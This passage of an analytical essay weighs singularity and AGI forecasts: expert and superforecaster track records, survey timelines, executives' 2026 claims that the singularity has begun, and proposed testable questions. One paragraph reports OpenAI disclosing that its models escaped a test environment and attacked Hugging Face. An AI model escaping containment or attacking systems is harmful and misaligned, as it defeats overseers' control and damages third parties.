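Armstrong and Kaj Sotala also studied AI predictions in general. Of the 95 they found that gave a date for human-level AI, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the prediction was made. That range is comfortable for forecasters because it is near enough to matter but too far off for anyone to hold them to it soon. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts, and like those that had already failed. Forecast timelines have become much shorter in recent years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this reflects real progress or the old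 habit of choosing a comfortable date.

### The sceptics' record

People who expected slow progress have also made mistakes, some of them easier to score. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for domain experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with an exceptional record on earlier questions. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the median AI expert gave it 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores.

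Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared distance between the probability someone gave and what happened, with 1 for an event that occurred and 0 for one that did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. On this question:

- superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² = 0.95
- AI experts: (1 − 0.086)² = 0.84
- someone who said 50 per cent: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25.

One bad score proves little, because a good forecaster who gives each of fifty events a 2 per cent chance should expect one of them to happen. But the tournament had three other questions about AI benchmarks, and AI beat the forecasts on those too. Across the four, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10 per cent, and AI experts about 25 per cent. The four questions are not independent, since they all depended on the same few years of progress in language models, but the forecasts underestimated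 that progress on every one.

An earlier contest had the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, asked professional forecasters in 2021 to predict progress on two difficult tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they expected the best system to score about 13 per cent by the middle of 2022, but it scored about 50 per cent. Forecasts were again too low in Steinhardt's contest for 2023, and machine-learning experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters.

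The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In one wave, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute asked about the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. It concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

This is strong evidence against relying on expert caution, but it comes from tests, and sceptics have a better record on what happens outside them. The speech-operated offices Kurzweil predicted did not arrive on time, and national productivity figures still show no clear break from trend. Forecasters seem to have underestimated what AI would be able to do and overestimated how quickly people would reorganise their lives around it. A singularity requires both highly capable AI and rapid reorganisation, unless it happens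 entirely inside AI companies.

### What the current dates are dates of

No large survey includes a question about the year of the singularity. Most are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds, and their definitions of it are quite different. The table includes the panel's latest results, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, and two questions on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. It also includes two answers from AI Impacts' large 2023 survey of AI researchers, which the organisation has since repeated.

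| Who and when | What counts | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts, June 2026 | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation; counts only if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, June 2026 | The same | 2047 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system that passes a basic Turing test, does well on school maths and a language test, and masters an old video game | August 2028 |
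| Metaculus, July 2026 | General AI: one system that passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well on broad tests of knowledge and coding | October 2032 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2116 |

The two AI Impacts rows are the best evidence of how much wording matters. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the researchers' answers to the two questions were 69 years apart. Experts and superforecasters on the institute's panel differ by only three years when they answer the same question.

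Conditions also move the dates. The panel's experts gave an 80 per cent chance that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 is their median only if that happens. Half of 80 per cent is 40, so they give AGI roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050, and the year in which they think it becomes more likely than not must be later. (This is rough, because the median of one answer does not combine exactly with the median of another.)

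The panel's AGI question also depends on what panellists will agree on, which is slightly different from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its first report on the panel after critics pointed out that, for an earlier question of this kind, it had presented forecasts of how other panellists would vote as though they were ordinary probabilities.

But definitions do not explain all of the spread. Metaculus requires a general AI to build a model car, while the institute leaves out physical work, which should make the institute's version easier. Metaculus users still expect theirs 18 years sooner. The institute's standard is harder in another way, because AI must beat excellent professionals in every occupation, but this is unlikely to account for the whole gap. The two groups probably also disagree about how fast AI is improving. The institute's dates are 24 and 21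 years away, inside the range that made Armstrong and Sotala suspicious, while the Metaculus dates are outside it.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts an earlier milestone, an "automated coder", which is AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August 2026, the team reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier since its previous update. An automated coder could arrive decades before machines can do every occupation, so the team's forecast and that of AI Impacts' respondents could both be right.

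A question about the speed of AI progress is more useful for assessing the singularity than one about AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median probability was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent for scenarios in which AI does better than human researchers on month-long projects. A decade earlier, AI Impacts asked researchers whether the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct, and half thought it was at least as likely as not.

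### People who say it has already begun

In 2026 several heads of technology companies went from forecasting the singularity to announcing that it had arrived. According to Fair Observer, the New York Times had reported in June 2023 that Silicon Valley was already confronting that idea.

Musk wrote in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity" and that 2026 was its year. Electrek (2026), a news site that is very critical of him, points out that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026 when that year passed. LaPresse (2026) reported that on a podcast in January he described the singularity as a point of no return, like the event horizon of a black hole, that leads to extraordinary abundance.

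Musk's comparison to a black hole makes his claim harder to check than he may have intended, because someone who falls into a large one would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon. To make "no return" testable, he would have to name something that people could have stopped in 2025 but can no longer stop, such as the training of more powerful models. Abundance is easier to test, since he could predict that the American economy will grow by at least 20 per cent, the threshold Nordhaus used, in some year before 2030.

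Altman followed in July, saying "we are now, like, in the singularity" and that this was the moment he and his colleagues used to joke about at lunch. According to Küstür's *Sam Altman “Artık tekilliğin içindeyiz” dedi* (2026), he said this about 17 minutes into an episode of the podcast *Relentless* released on 25 July. ABC News, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), takes him to mean that AI can now improve itself.

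Altman had argued in "The Gentle Singularity" (2025) that the change would be gradual. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, points out a difficulty with this view. If the transformation begins while daily life still seems normal, people can treat each new AI ability as another sign that it has begun. Altman's continuous exponential also has no special year, so it gives no reason to date the singularity to 2026 rather than 2016. He could make the claim testable by adopting the pilot study's question as a test and predicting six years of progress in the next two.

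At about the time he spoke, traders on the prediction market Polymarket gave only an 11 per cent chance that OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity*. Announcing AGI ought to be the smaller claim, since most people expect AGI to come before a singularity. But it would have settled the traders' bets, whereas OpenAI's head can use the vaguer word "singularity" without consequences for the company.

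The announcement came days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve more than an escape. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, but these models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down. Future incidents could be judged by the same criteria.

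In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus takes the definitions one at a time and argues that people can still switch AI off, have not merged with it, and can still see some way into the future. He also lists ten things that AI as good as the best humans should be able to do. In July he counted at most two that existing systems could do, but AI has advanced since then, so the count needs repeating. The list comes from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027.

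Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made the most careful case in a lecture to economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October (Clark 2026, in *Import AI 477*). He defines the singularity as AI speeding up the whole of science until people struggle to keep up, and he thinks 2026 has provided convincing evidence that this has begun. He cites AI systems that operate laboratory equipment, AI contributions to long-standing mathematical problems, and viruses and drug candidates that researchers designed with AI.

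Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, describes how OpenAI published 722 papers in October, generated by an unreleased model, that addressed more than 370 outstanding problems in mathematics. Mathematicians may need months or years to work through the papers. The mathematics is impressive and fits Clark's definition rather well, but it is only one field, and one in which AI doesn't have to wait for experiments. Kahn's examples from biology show that AI takes part in research, but not that biology as a whole has sped up. He also says that research productivity has been falling for half a century. A fair test would be whether it rises, for example whether the number of researchers needed for each new approved drug falls by half within ten years.

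According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), Clark also gave economists an extreme, "singularity-esque" scenario in which American output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. That is a rise of 43 per cent in four years, or about 9.4 per cent a year. Such growth would be exceptionally fast, but it is less than half of Nordhaus's threshold. People could therefore disagree about whether it was a singularity unless they had agreed on a threshold beforehand.

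Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity "as of January 1st". According to Kahn, their evidence was that new sign-ups were up 50 per cent on the year before, more than twice as many people used Stripe's service for setting up companies, and the typical new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. Stripe's figures cover only its own customers, so some of this growth could have come from competitors. An analysis of census data found a 20 per cent jump in one-person firms since 2025 but hardly any change in the number of larger new firms. Something has changed for people who start small companies, but "singularity" seems too strong a word for it.

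Others were more cautious. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that humanity was in the "foothills of the singularity". Marcus calls this a safer claim, and it is, partly because "foothills" has no clear starting point. Late in the year Alexander Wang, Meta's head of AI, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams reported, and warned that what people do over the next year will matter greatly.

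Almost all of these statements are about AI that improves AI or speeds up science. Two come closer to the collective version. In one, Musk called Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, "the very early stages of the singularity" (Ma, 2026, *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk*). Moltbook was poor evidence for this, because its agents rarely answered one another's questions when Li and colleagues tested it.

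The other is by Evans and colleagues, who end their article by claiming that the intelligence explosion is in a real sense "already here". They find it in the debates inside reasoning models, in mixed teams of people and AI, in agents that copy themselves and work together, and in the questions these raise about governance. All of these exist, but their existence doesn't show that anything is accelerating, as an explosion implies. The claim would be testable if they predicted, say, that each new generation of agents will gain more from teamwork than the last. The results of Kim, Gu and colleagues suggest the opposite might happen, because teams helped less once a single agent was already fairly good.

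*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), by the AI researcher Marcus Hutter, argues that minds that speed up along with everything else would experience progress at a normal pace, while ordinary humans left behind would soon be unable to recognise what they saw as intelligence. If he is right, neither group could tell from experience whether an intelligence explosion was happening. This is another reason to insist on outside measurements that would still work, such as a calendar, a sealed set of problems or a count of approved drugs.

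### Questions a global brain could fail

The collective claim is even harder to score, because it usually has no date, threshold or resolution criteria. Heylighen is a partial exception, because in 2007 he gave most of his predictions a window that ends in 2027. The web now learns from its users, as he predicted, in recommendation systems for example, but the tunnels he expected do not deliver groceries to people's basements. His main prediction, that there would be an obvious superorganism within half a century, has a date but no agreed way to tell whether it has come true. Three draft questions show what a more testable version might look like.

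**Will a mixed network beat the best single AI system by the end of 2030?** Organisers would choose 200 unpublished problems in ten fields and publish the grading rules before anyone saw the problems. A network of at least 1,000 people with any number of AI agents would compete against the best single AI system, with the same time and computing budget. The network would have to solve at least 20 percentage points more of the problems, and do it again on a fresh set. If both sides were equally good and solved about half, luck alone would often produce a gap of 5 points, but almost never one of 20.

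This applies the standard that a group must outperform its best member, and adds a date. The standard can be tested easily in forecasting, where predictions can be checked against events. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, argues in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that superforecasters and AI should work together rather than one replacing the other. Because the company has an interest in the result, someone else should run the test.

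Even a clear win would leave much untested. The AI agents might do all the useful work, so the organisers would need a team of agents alone for comparison. They would also have to decide whether a company's product that secretly runs a thousand copies of itself counts as a single system. Solving 200 problems that a network can finish in a week is weak evidence of whether a society can run a health service. A 20-point lead would also fall far short of Bostrom's threshold.

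**When the next pandemic begins, will half the world's people have a vaccine within six months?** The clock would start when scientists publish the pathogen's genome and stop when half of humanity has received a first dose. For Covid-19 this took nearly two years. Heylighen expects a global brain to notice threats and respond to them quickly. This question tests that expectation because success would depend on laboratories, factories, lorries and people agreeing to be injected, which no single clever machine could manage without society's cooperation.

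The forecast might never resolve, since there may be no suitable pandemic for decades. It could also resolve just because a government already had the right vaccine in stock. Even a real success would show only that the world had become very good at one task. It might have done so under firm central command, which is nearly the opposite of the self-organising network that Heylighen describes.

**By 2035, will a large network be easier to predict as one agent than as many members?** Researchers would announce twenty changes to the rules or circumstances of a network with at least 100 million participants. One team would predict the results with a model that gives the network a single set of goals, and another would use the best available model of its members. The network would count as an agent if the single-agent model's errors were at most half as large as the other model's. This adapts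 the test that Jørgensen and colleagues used on their simulated voters.

Unlike the other two, this question tests whether society is becoming a single unit. But a network could pass the test and still be stupid. A crowd that reliably panics is easy to predict as a unit, as is a market that always follows the same fashion. The result also would not show whether the network feels anything, or whether its goals are good for the people in it.
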